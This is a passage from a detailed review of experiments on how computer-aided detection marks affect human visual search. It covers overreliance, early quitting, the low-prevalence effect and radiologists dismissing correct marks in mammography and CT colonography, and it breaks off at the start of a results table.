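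The hard-to-identify experiment is a problem for this explanation. People with the aid looked at less of the display there too, but they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked Ts, and the aid did not significantly improve their performance. A fixed search time can explain why they looked at less, but not why they missed significantly more unmarked Ts in only one of the experiments.

The most likely reason is that they gave up different things. When all the letters are easy to see, a person can skip the background and still check every letter, but in heavy noise she would skip letters too. It is also possible that the marks hurt performance in the hard-to-identify experiment but the groups were too small to reveal it.

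Li and colleagues found some support for the first explanation when they drew yellow boxes around all 24 letters in a noisy display. The boxes gave no hint about which letter was the T, but they reduced misses of the faintest Ts, mainly those in which people had never looked at the T. Fixations also landed closer to the letters when the boxes were there. Marks therefore do not necessarily narrow a search, and the danger comes from marking only some places.

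### Marks that make people stop early

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested whether people neglect unmarked targets less when the aid is poor. They analysed data from 163 people, nearly all tested online, who looked for a T among 12 letters in noise. One third of the displays contained a T. One group had no aid. For the other two groups, a red circle appeared on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. When a T was present, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in the reliable group and 25% of the time in the unreliable group. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the circles were.

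| | No aid | Unreliable aid | Reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when an L was circled instead | – | 62% | 42% |
| All Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time to answer "absent" with an L circled | – | 4,511 ms | 3,282 ms |
| Time to answer "absent" with no circle | 4,379 ms | 4,427 ms | 3,534 ms |

People with the reliable aid did best overall, with a clearly higher d′ than people without an aid (2.87 versus 2.12). But when the circle was in the wrong place, they found far fewer Ts than people without one. People with the unreliable aid still looked at the circled letter early, judging by how quickly they responded when it was the T. They then searched the rest of the display as thoroughly as people without an aid. So the unreliable aid did not do the harm one would expect from the 56% figure from 2012.

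The response times suggest that people with the reliable aid missed Ts because they stopped searching too soon, which Moher and colleagues call early quitting. These people were also quick on displays without a circle, so most of the time saved was not a reaction to the circle itself. The circle shortened their search by a further 252 milliseconds.

This conflicts with the finding from 2012 that total search time did not change. The two tasks differed in ways that could matter. The earlier aid could mark several letters in one display, and inspecting them all takes time. In the 2024 experiment, a display never had more than one circle, and displays without a circle never contained a T. Participants do not seem to have worked out this second rule, since those with the reliable aid thought 18% of such displays had a T. Still, some may have sensed that displays without a circle were safer to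 leave.

Stopping early was also partly sensible. Of 120 displays with the reliable aid, 40 contain a T, and on 10 of these the circle is around an L. Another 40 contain no T but have a circle around an L. When the circled letter is an L, the chance of a T elsewhere is therefore 10 in 50, or 20%, down from at least one in three before the circle was checked. With the unreliable aid, the chance is 30 in 70, or 43%, so finding an L inside the circle is a reason to keep looking.

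Participants had a fair idea of how likely a T was to be elsewhere after a wrong circle. When asked, they gave average estimates of 23% for the reliable aid and 37% for the unreliable one. Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those figures are shares of all displays with a circle, including those in which the circle was right.

The same reasoning applies to the 2012 experiments. Half of those displays contained a T, and the aid left a quarter of the Ts unmarked. If a person checked all the marks and found only Ls, there was still a 20% chance of a T among the other letters. She could reasonably have searched them less carefully than someone with no aid, who started with a 50% chance of a T. Whether she cut her search too short depends on how much a missed T matters compared with the time saved, and a missed cancer matters a great deal.

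### Is it the mark or what people expect from it?

Expectation cannot be the only cause of early quitting, because an irrelevant object can have the same effect. Shaikh and colleagues asked 40 people to look for an upright blue line among tilted ones. On half of the displays, one of the tilted lines was large and red. People missed 6.5% of the targets when the red line was present and 4.2% when it was absent. On displays without a target, they answered 76 milliseconds sooner and looked at about 6% less of the display when the red line was present. The red line increased both misses in which people never looked directly at the target and misses in which they did.

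After the first eye movement, people avoided the red line. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the effort of ignoring it left people less able to guide their search. This explanation does not easily apply to an aid's marks, because people want to look at those.

In *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation. They assume that people gather evidence for "present" and "absent" as they search, and answer when the evidence for either one reaches a limit. An eye-catching object might lower the limit for "absent", so that people need less evidence before giving up, or it might leave the limit unchanged and supply a burst of evidence at the start.

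To decide between these explanations, they varied the direction of the large red line. When it was tilted like the ordinary non-targets, participants missed more targets and answered "absent" faster. When it was upright like the target, participants missed fewer targets and answered "absent" more slowly. In a second experiment, the upright line again slowed the "absent" answers but did not reduce misses. A burst of evidence for "present" can explain the slower answers, whereas a lower limit for "absent" cannot. Peng, He and colleagues (2025) report a similar reversal in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target turns early quitting into delayed quitting*.

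If the same holds for an aid's marks, people should stop searching sooner after a false mark on something plainly harmless and search longer after one on a convincing look-alike. This would fit the 2012 results, in which people missed more unmarked targets in the experiment where false marks fell on obvious Ls, but not in the one where they fell on T-like Ls. However, the noise also differed between those experiments, so the results cannot confirm this explanation.

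### Graded marks

An ordinary mark is either present or absent, so the person searching cannot see whether the software was nearly certain or only just over its threshold, or whether an unmarked place just missed it. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested marks that showed the software's confidence at every location. People had 15 seconds to click on all ten 2s in an array of 100 handwritten digits. With graded marks, each digit was darker the more confident a simulated aid was that it was a 2. With on-off marks, every digit above 50% confidence was dark and the rest were pale.

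Forty-one people completed the comparison, in which all the simulated aids were weak. They found more targets with graded marks than with on-off marks, which were barely better than no marks. In another experiment, each array contained at most two targets and people decided when to stop. Graded marks did not change how long people searched arrays without a target, and people found more targets when the aid was better. This suggests that graded marks do not necessarily make people quit early. But the experiment did not include on-off marks, so it cannot show whether those would have been worse.

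Kneusel and Mozer knew of one other comparison, by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe. In that study, people judged which of six patches of coloured dots was most likely to be a target. The simulated aid either put grey rings around suspicious patches or put rings around all the patches, with colours showing the strength of the evidence. People separated targets from non-targets somewhat better with the coloured rings. The advantage was weaker in a second experiment, where some sessions had targets on only 10% of trials. In a third experiment, graded marks also helped when they appeared only on patches above the threshold.

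Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because a graded mark carries more information than an on-off one. The display also had only six clearly visible patches, so there was little background to neglect. The results support showing an aid's confidence, but they are not evidence that doing so would have helped people find the unmarked Ts.

### From letters to X-rays

Studies have found similar effects with radiologists, who have more skill than students looking for letters and more reason to be careful. Kneusel and Mozer describe one by Zheng and colleagues (2001), in which an accurate aid improved radiologists' performance and poorer aids reduced it, mainly because the radiologists missed more unmarked targets. With the unreliable circles, by contrast, people searched the rest of the display as well as ever. Radiologists may find it harder to adjust to a poor aid, or may have had too little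 time to learn how poor it was.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read screening mammograms with and without an AI aid. With the aid, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Diagnostic Imaging reports that coverage of the breast fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, while reading time did not change significantly (29.4 seconds without the aid and 30.8 with it). This repeats the 2012 pattern in trained readers. Looking at less of the breast is an advantage as long as the aid marks the cancers, but these averages do not show whether radiologists found the cancers it missed.

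Participants in the 2012 study also saw the marks as soon as the display appeared, whereas many hospitals have used CAD only after a first unaided reading. Half of the displays contained a T, while fewer than one woman in a hundred screened has cancer. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) repeated the letter search with rarer targets and found that on-off marks reduced detection of unmarked targets even more. When people instead had to query the aid, they missed no more unmarked targets than they did without it.

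## Rare cancers in laboratory mammograms: what searchers expect to find

People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target, is low. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a worry in breast screening, where nearly every image is free of cancer. Detection software adds a complication, because cancer is even less likely in an image it has checked and left unmarked.

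Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 by asking people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, rather like the contents of a suitcase on an X-ray. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

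The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the Association for Psychological Science describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff pointed out that any single sign of breast cancer can be about ten times rarer than the disease.

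### Radiologists in the clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect also occurs in experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with a cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, under fictitious names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%.

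In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible enough to find. Lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the misses, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

False alarms were also lower in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but not significantly so. The criterion calculated from the four rates was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. However, d′ also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4, which greater caution alone would not cause. These are rough figures that pool several readers, and the clinic may also have differed from the laboratory in other ways, such as time pressure.

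Earlier evidence from radiology was mixed. Evans and colleagues cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases overall. A later analysis of the same data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, which is consistent with a change in their criterion. The radiologists in the clinic missed cancers even though they had CAD marks available, but the published results do not separate the cancers that the software had marked from those it had not.

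### Why people miss rare targets

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. After a long run of empty displays they answer "absent" faster, sometimes before their eyes have reached the target. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite an eye-tracking experiment by Rich and colleagues in which most misses of rare targets were search errors of this kind. Slowing people down does not eliminate the effect, which persisted when quick answers were penalized and when people had to wait a minimum time before each answer.

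Alternatively, people may look at a rare target but demand more evidence before reporting it. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments from 2007 in which rarity raised people's criterion and left d′ unchanged. For *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout and colleagues tracked people's gaze in some experiments as they searched ordinary displays. In others, they showed items in rapid succession, which leaves people little control over where they look or how long they search. According to Collins and Schmidt's summary of the work in a conference abstract, people fail to recognise rare targets even when they look directly at them. Such misses would count as recognition or decision errors.

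The Multiple Decision Model, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, combines these explanations. In the model, when targets are rare, people both stop searching sooner and need more evidence from each item they inspect before calling it a target. Peltier and Becker later found signs of both in eye movements. The model also predicts fewer false alarms when targets are rare, because people should be less willing to report anything doubtful.

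People searching for a rare target expect it less, and they have also had less practice at recognising it because they have seen it less often. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) used eye tracking to try to separate these two effects in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*. The distinction matters for remedies, because telling people that more targets are coming would change only what they expect.

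A third explanation is that people who press "absent" hundreds of times in a row may press it again out of habit, even though they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this with twenty people who looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Ten of them could reverse their previous answer with the escape key, and the other ten could not.

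People without the correction key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%. They used it almost only to correct misses, and before corrections they had missed nearly as many rare tools as the group without it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually noticed the tool but answered too quickly. But with only ten people, the remaining difference between 4% and 10% could be real even though it was not statistically significant.

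Later experiments found that correction removes only part of the effect. In their first experiment, Kunar and colleagues had 24 people search mammograms for a cancer. When cancers were rare, corrections reduced misses from 18.5% to 10.2%, still above the 0.7% missed when cancers were common. When the same people searched for a letter, misses after correction rose from 15.4% when the target was common to 32.1% when it was rare.

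Fleck and Mitroff thought hasty key presses were unlikely to explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They therefore doubted that rarity was an important cause of missed disease. The clinical results of Evans and colleagues make that conclusion hard to maintain.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while searching for common or rare targets. Mind wandering could lead to any of the three kinds of miss, since a distracted person may skip part of an image or look at a target without taking it in.

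Several attempts to reduce the effect have relied on showing people more targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that part of the benefit came from people becoming more willing to report a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a related method in which experimenters scatter known targets through the task and tell people whether they were right.

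*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a different approach. People had to pick out the item most similar to the target on every display, whether or not a target was there, so they could not answer "absent" after a quick glance. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each.

### Adding an aid

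Kunar and colleagues then tested what happens when software marks some of the rare cancers. Their participants were mostly in their early twenties, and the researchers don't mention any radiological training. The researchers pasted a picture of one particular cancer onto real mammograms of healthy breasts and taught participants to recognise it. They made sure that anyone who looked at the cancer could clearly distinguish it.

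In their second experiment, another 24 people searched with a simulated aid that drew a red box. The box surrounded the cancer in 60% of the images with cancer and was in the wrong place in 20%. The other 20% had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. The experimenters told participants that the box was usually right but could be wrong or missing. The table shows the share of cancers missed, after corrections, and includes the group without the aid for comparison.

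| Situation | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Aid used, box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Aid used, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid used, no box on the image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, a correct box helped searchers, but the aid as a whole did not. When the three kinds of image are weighted by how common they were, searchers missed 11.5% of cancers with the aid and 10.2% without it.

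Kunar and colleagues call this pattern overreliance. They found that people missed significantly more cancers on images without a box than the earlier group had missed with no aid. The two groups are not fully comparable, because people with the aid read 5,000 images in the rare-cancer condition and the earlier group read 1,000, so boredom may account for some of the difference.

Searchers' expectations may explain more. In the rare-cancer condition, only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a cancer, or one in 188. If a person checked a box and found nothing, the chance of a cancer elsewhere in the image was about one in 60, close to the overall rate of one in 50. The aid thus left cancers much rarer in images without a box, and people missed more cancers there than when the box was in the wrong place.

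When cancers were rare, people also dismissed images without a box quickly, correctly answering "absent" after an average of 669 milliseconds, which is enough time for only two or three fixations. This suggests that they stopped searching too soon, but Kunar and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not separate search errors from recognition errors.

The red box was also very large, about nine degrees wide and high, and covered more than a third of the picture. It marked a part of the breast to search more than a particular spot. In Kunar's later experiments, the box was only 1.1 degrees across and there were again fewer misses when it was right, so the basic pattern does not depend on the box's size.

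Radiologists seem to show a similar effect, although there is less evidence for it. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses that the software had not marked. Masses were far more common in those images than in real screening. Radiologists also search for cancers of many shapes, which is harder than looking for a single one they have just memorised.

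### Finding a mass and judging it

In three further experiments, Kunar and colleagues used four cancers and four benign (harmless) masses. People first said whether a mass was present and then whether it was a cancer. Without an aid, they missed 8.5% of the cancers when masses were common and 20% when they were rare. Their false alarm rate did not fall when masses became rare (10.8% versus 13.1%), contrary to the Multiple Decision Model. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people struggled to keep so many different targets in mind.

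Participants received no feedback on their answers, which might matter. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) use results from many experiments to examine how feedback is related to changes in criterion. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces both correct reports and false alarms, so the results from the mammogram experiments are unusual.

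When the researchers added the aid, people missed 3% of rare cancers inside the box, 16% of those on images with no box and 24% of those outside a wrongly placed box. Misses were more common with a wrong box than with no box, the reverse of the earlier experiment. The different chances of finding a cancer in each kind of image therefore cannot fully explain the misses. People had several kinds of mass to remember, so they may have relied more on the box to decide what counted as a mass.

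People also now missed about the same proportion of cancers whether masses were common or rare. Kunar and colleagues tested a new group only with common masses, to check whether habits from the long sessions with rare masses had carried over. This group still missed 18% of the cancers outside the box.

The box affected how well people identified masses as well as whether they found them. In the first experiment with both the aid and several masses, when people reported a mass, they correctly identified 72% of the cancers inside the box and 74% on images without a box, but only 60% outside a wrongly placed box. The group tested only with common masses showed a smaller drop, from about 81% to 72%.

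Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed anything outside the box was probably harmless. If people did assume this, they were mistaken. The aid boxed benign masses as often as cancers, so a mass outside the box was no more likely to be benign than one inside it.

Part of this result may be an artifact of the scoring, because people never pointed to the mass they had found. In the first of these experiments, they reported a mass on about 46% of the healthy images with a box, so they probably also responded to the box on some images where the real mass was elsewhere. Those responses would have counted as hits, but people would have had to guess what kind of mass it was. This can hardly explain the drop in the last group, who reported a mass on only 11% of the healthy images with a box.

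Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, again found that a misplaced box led people to mistake cancers for benign masses. They regard this as an effect on the decision rather than on the search. They note that it has not appeared in all of their laboratory's experiments, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for missed cancers, which occurred in every experiment. If the effect is real, directing radiologists' eyes to the rest of the breast would not be enough, because they could find a cancer there and still dismiss it.

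### Marks on request, or after a first reading

One possible remedy is to show the marks only after an unaided reading, which Kunar says US regulators required. She compared different arrangements with students, who saw 1,000 images in each condition, 10% of which showed a cancer.

In the first experiment, 20 students read some images with marks visible from the start. On the rest, they answered first and could then ask to see the marks. They asked on only 34% of these images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of the cancers when the marks were optional, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate fell from 30% to 17%. Because d′ was the same in both conditions, making the marks optional mainly traded false alarms for misses.

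Many students also answered too quickly. Kunar excluded one who, in one condition, had responded to most images in under a fifth of a second, and discarded 14% of the other students' answers as implausibly fast or slow.

In the second experiment, students always gave a first answer before the marks appeared, and could then change it. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends this arrangement for all clinical settings.

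That recommendation goes further than Kunar's evidence. The benefit came from images with the mark in the wrong place. Students spent only about half a second on the second look, far too little to search the breast again. Kunar's explanation is that they trusted the software to have found a cancer they had missed. But students who changed their answers because of a misplaced mark got credit for cancers they had not seen. In a clinic, they might send a woman who has cancer for tests because of a spot where there is none. Overall d′ did not improve in this experiment either. Kunar recognises the problem and suggests that future participants click on the cancer.

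Students also missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the marks came after their first answer (11%) than when they came with the image (6%). Kunar suspects that students preferred to keep the opinion they had already formed, which is confirmation bias. This looks like discounting, because they saw a correct mark around a visible cancer and still cleared the image.

### Does a promised second look make the first one careless?

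When an aid shows its marks only after a first search, people may also do that first search less carefully. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with 52 non-experts. Each person searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium specks, both with and without such an aid.

When people expected marks, they looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. But they did no worse on unmarked targets and much better on marked ones. They may have skipped places unlikely to contain a target, or their performance on unmarked targets may have dropped too little for the experiment to detect.

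Kunar argues that her results are evidence against this safety-net effect, because people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first search than when they were shown from the start. But a careless first search could still produce fewer misses than a search disrupted from the start by misplaced marks. Testing whether the first search suffers requires comparing it with a search by people who expect no help, as Du-Crow and colleagues did. They found some evidence that the first search was less thorough, but not that people missed more targets.

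Incentives could matter too. In the letter search by Drew, Guthrie and Reback, having to query the aid did no harm. Kunar notes that people in that study earned points for good results. This may have encouraged them to use the aid more than her students did.

### Warning people about the aid

Kunar and Watson tried to reduce overreliance by changing what they told people about the aid. In their first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the marks greatly helped people find cancers, and the other half read that a wrong mark was likely to make them miss a cancer. The two groups performed about equally well.

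The researchers then tried stronger wording with 40 new people. One group read that the marks had accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use them. The other group read that the marks were often wrong and were told, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the other group when the marks were wrong, and missed no more cancers when the marks were right.

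The evidence for fewer misses was weak. Kunar and Watson calculated that the difference was only about twice as likely if the wording mattered as if it did not. Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When they repeated it with cancers in 10% of images, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses significantly. People appear to have become more careful about accepting a mark, but not much better at searching the rest of the breast.

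The experiments also lacked a group that received neutral instructions, so the difference between the groups may have arisen partly because praise for the aid made people rely on it more. The marks influenced even people told to ignore them, perhaps because it is hard not to look at a red box.

The warning's accuracy depended on how common cancer was in the images. The share of boxes that were correctly placed fell from 57% when half of the images contained a cancer to 20% when 10% did, because the aid had many more healthy images on which to raise false alerts. The share would be lower still at real screening rates. Telling radiologists how many marks are wrong would be accurate, but telling them to ignore the marks would deprive them of the software's help in finding cancers.

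### Messages without a mark

If red boxes mislead people only by attracting their eyes, removing the boxes should solve the problem. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced them with a written message beside the mammogram that gave no location. Each of the four experiments had 36 to 39 participants, and 30 of the 300 images (10%) contained a cancer. The aid correctly signalled 20 of the cancers and gave false alerts on 90 of the 270 healthy images.

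Depending on the experiment, the alert read "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two experiments, messages appeared only when the aid detected a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, so people also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

On average, people still missed more cancers when the aid failed to signal them and raised more false alarms after a false alert, so a box that attracts the eyes cannot be the only cause of overreliance. The messages mainly changed people's criterion, making them less willing to report a cancer when the aid had not suggested one. This may reflect a change in judgement, but people could also have stopped searching sooner.

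The gap in misses between signalled and unsignalled cancers was larger when every image had a message. People may search less when a message says there is no cancer than when no alert appears. False alarms did not differ between the four versions. People missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics.

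The benefit of firmer wording is less certain than that of fewer messages. People missed fewer cancers overall with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely", but they also relied more on the aid, which the researchers wanted to reduce. In the experiment that used "Cancer Likely" only for suspected cancers, people missed more of the cancers the aid had flagged than of those it had not. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this. It did not happen when the same wording appeared alongside "Cancer Not Likely", so doubt about the word "likely" is probably not the reason. None of the four experiments tested people without an aid, so it is unknown whether even the best message would help them find more cancers than they would alone.

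## Missed breast cancers that the computer marked and radiologists dismissed

The students Kunar tested sometimes cleared an image even after a correct mark appeared around a visible cancer. Radiologists do the same with real mammograms. Most of the evidence concerns CAD software from the 1990s and 2000s, which typically put about two false marks on each case. It does not cover the AI whose flags radiologists now handle in large screening programmes.

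### Correct marks that changed nothing

Robert Nishikawa and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested whether radiologists recognise an overlooked cancer once software points it out. For *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), they collected film mammograms from 300 women. Of these women, 234 stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The other 66 had 69 cancers that radiologists had missed in routine screening, although at least one of two experts could see each one on the old films.

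Eight radiologists first read every case without the software, noting each suspicious place and how confident they were that the woman needed further tests. They then looked at the software's marks and could revise their answers. Health Imaging's *AJR* reports that sensitivity rose from 55% to 61%, while the average number of women recalled rose from 76 to 86. Both increases were statistically significant. An overall score for locating cancers and telling them from healthy tissue rose only from 0.641 to 0.659, a difference that could be due to chance.

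The best-known result is that radiologists ignored 71% of correct marks, but this figure is easy to misread. It covers only marks on cancers that the radiologist had overlooked on her own. There were 13 of these for the average radiologist, who accepted 3.75 and ignored 9.25. The reported averages give a rough account of what happened to all 69 cancers:

| What the average radiologist did | Cancers |
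|---|---|
| Found the cancer before seeing the marks | 38 |
| Overlooked it, then accepted a correct mark | 4 |
| Overlooked it, then ignored a correct mark | 9 |
| Overlooked it, and the software had not marked it | 18 |

If she had accepted every correct mark, her sensitivity would have been about 74%.

That does not mean she should have followed the marks more often. The software also made about 600 false marks, so only about 2% of the marks that might have told her something new were on a cancer. She accepted 29% of those correct marks, while the false marks led to at most ten extra recalls. Radiologists were therefore fairly good at telling correct marks from false ones. Whether they discounted the marks also depends on how suspicious the ignored cancers looked, which these averages do not show.

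Less experienced radiologists relied on the marks more, gained more from them and ignored fewer correct ones. They may have had more to gain, or the more experienced radiologists may have learned from years of false marks to expect little from them. All eight radiologists were reading a set with far more cancers than they would see in a clinic, and a radiologist had already missed each of those cancers once.

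### What the mark rules out

A correct mark shows a radiologist where the overlooked cancer is. If she inspects the marked area and still clears the case, the error lies in recognition or judgement, not in search. Nishikawa favoured judgement as the explanation when he presented early results in 2006. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, radiologists mistakenly believed the marked cancers were benign.

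The argument assumes that the radiologist inspected the marked spot, but nobody recorded the radiologists' eye movements. In British studies of similar software, the marks appeared on a paper printout or on a small copy of the mammogram on a separate screen, so the reader had to find the same spot on the film. A reader tired of false marks might glance at the marks and never look back at the film.

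Mammograms show each breast from two angles. Radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one. Perhaps they took the missing second mark as evidence against cancer, which would be an error of judgement. But cancers marked in only one view tend to be fainter, so radiologists might have rejected those marks more often anyway.

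If they did use the missing mark as evidence, it was unreliable. At the same conference, Stamatia Destounis presented a study in which software marked 65% of masses in only one view. She advised radiologists not to dismiss such marks too quickly, and to check earlier mammograms or take an extra view.

### Eye movements in the colon

Researchers have recorded readers' eye movements during CT colonography, in which software turns a CT scan into a simulated flight through the colon. Readers look for polyps, growths on the colon wall that can become cancerous. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an experiment by Emma Helbren and colleagues in which 42 readers watched videos of 15 flights with and without computer marks. Each video contained one polyp.

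Readers looked at the polyp sooner when it was marked, after 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58. They identified 87% of polyps when they were marked and 74% when they were not, so they still failed to report about one marked polyp in eight. The marks also held inexperienced readers' attention for longer. Helbren and colleagues warned that a marked polyp might distract readers from an unmarked one on screen at the same time, but they could not test this because each video showed only one polyp.

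Diagnostic Imaging's *Rads Should Rely on Decision-Making, Not Detection, Skills* describes a related study in which 42 radiologists watched 30 videos, half of them with marks. When they failed to report a polyp, they had looked at it in 97% of cases. With or without marks, they looked at hard-to-classify polyps for 29% of the time these were on screen, compared with 43% for easier ones.

So readers did look at marked polyps that they then dismissed. Lead researcher Andrew Plumb and his colleagues wrote that radiologists "dismissed them swiftly even when they were marked correctly by CAD". Health Imaging's *Radiologists give small polyps only cursory glances, leading to lots of false-negatives* reports that the researchers thought these looks were too brief for a proper assessment. That sounds closer to a recognition error than to a considered decision, although the researchers recommended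 training in decision-making.

These results do not transfer directly to mammograms. The colonography video moves the viewer towards the polyp along a fixed route. In *Tracking eye gaze during interpretation of endoluminal three-dimensional CT colonography* (2014), readers' eyes followed the polyp in 760 of 787 observations. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to search four still images, so she has more opportunity to skip a marked place.

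### Why the remaining marks are hard to accept

HealthExec's *Why do rads often dismiss polyps correctly identified by CAD* reports that Stuart Taylor and colleagues studied 111 polyps that software had marked correctly. Unaided readers were more likely to miss small polyps. But among the polyps that at least one reader had missed, the marks were less likely to improve detection of the larger ones.

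Taylor and colleagues suspected that readers had already found most of the large polyps without help. The remaining polyps were often flat or irregular, and readers mistook the correct marks on them for false ones. Something similar probably happened in the Chicago study. Radiologists had already found the obvious cancers before the marks appeared, so the 71% describes their response to marks on unusually difficult cancers.

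Faintness also affects whether readers dismiss a correct mark. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks on lung nodules, and 25 of those 32 nodules were hard or very hard to see. Practice did not help, as the readers dismissed 16 correct marks in each half of the study.

### Marks and recalls in British screening

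A larger set of mammograms gave more favourable results. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) used about 10,000 mammograms from two British screening centres. The women had attended screening in 1996, so the researchers knew who had later developed cancer. Each mammogram went to one of eight experienced readers, who searched it unaided and then viewed the computer's marks.

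The readers had first trained with the software for two months. The share of cancers in the practice sets fell from 25% to 5% to get them used to dismissing marks when cancer is uncommon. The table shows how often they recommended recall for women with cancer and for a random sample of healthy women.

| Mammogram | Recalled |
|---|---|
| Cancer, with a mark on it | 97 of 119 (82%) |
| Cancer, with marks only elsewhere | 21 of 85 (25%) |
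| Cancer, no marks at all | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| Healthy, with at least one mark | 40 of 555 (7%) |
| Healthy, no marks | 5 of 306 (2%) |

Readers therefore cleared only 18% of the women with a correctly marked cancer. This is consistent with the 71% from Chicago because the British figure includes cancers that readers had found before they saw any marks.

The table also doesn't show that the marks caused the recalls, because the same cancers tend to be easy for both software and people to detect. The software marked 80 of the 85 cancers that the original readers had found in 1996, but only 17% of those diagnosed later, many of which were probably invisible at the time. Some of the 21 women with marks only elsewhere may also have been recalled because of a harmless spot.

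The software drew larger marks where it had stronger evidence, a simple version of the graded marks that Kneusel and Mozer tested with handwritten digits. Readers recalled 49 of 52 women whose cancerous mass had a large mark, but 17 of 24 with a small one. For calcium specks, the size of the mark made no significant difference to recall among women with cancer. But among healthy women whose specks were marked, readers recalled 5 of 11 with a large mark and 2 of 72 with a small one.

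Readers may have trusted the larger marks more, whether or not those marks were correct. But the places with large marks probably also looked more suspicious even without the marks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show readers the same image with marks of different sizes.

### When the software left the cancer unmarked

Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that readers had recalled 29 women whose cancers the computer had not marked, and concluded that the missing marks had not misled the readers. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found a large difference between aided and unaided reading of the same cancers.

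Alberdi and colleagues built on a British trial in which 50 readers had read 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection software. On average, the software had neither helped nor harmed the readers. But the trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues put together a harder set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The software had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of the 30 cancer cases. In 11 it had marked only places away from the cancer, and in 9 it had marked nothing.

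Twenty readers from the trial saw these cases with the software's output. They did so poorly that the researchers then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it.

| Share of correct decisions | With the software | Without it |
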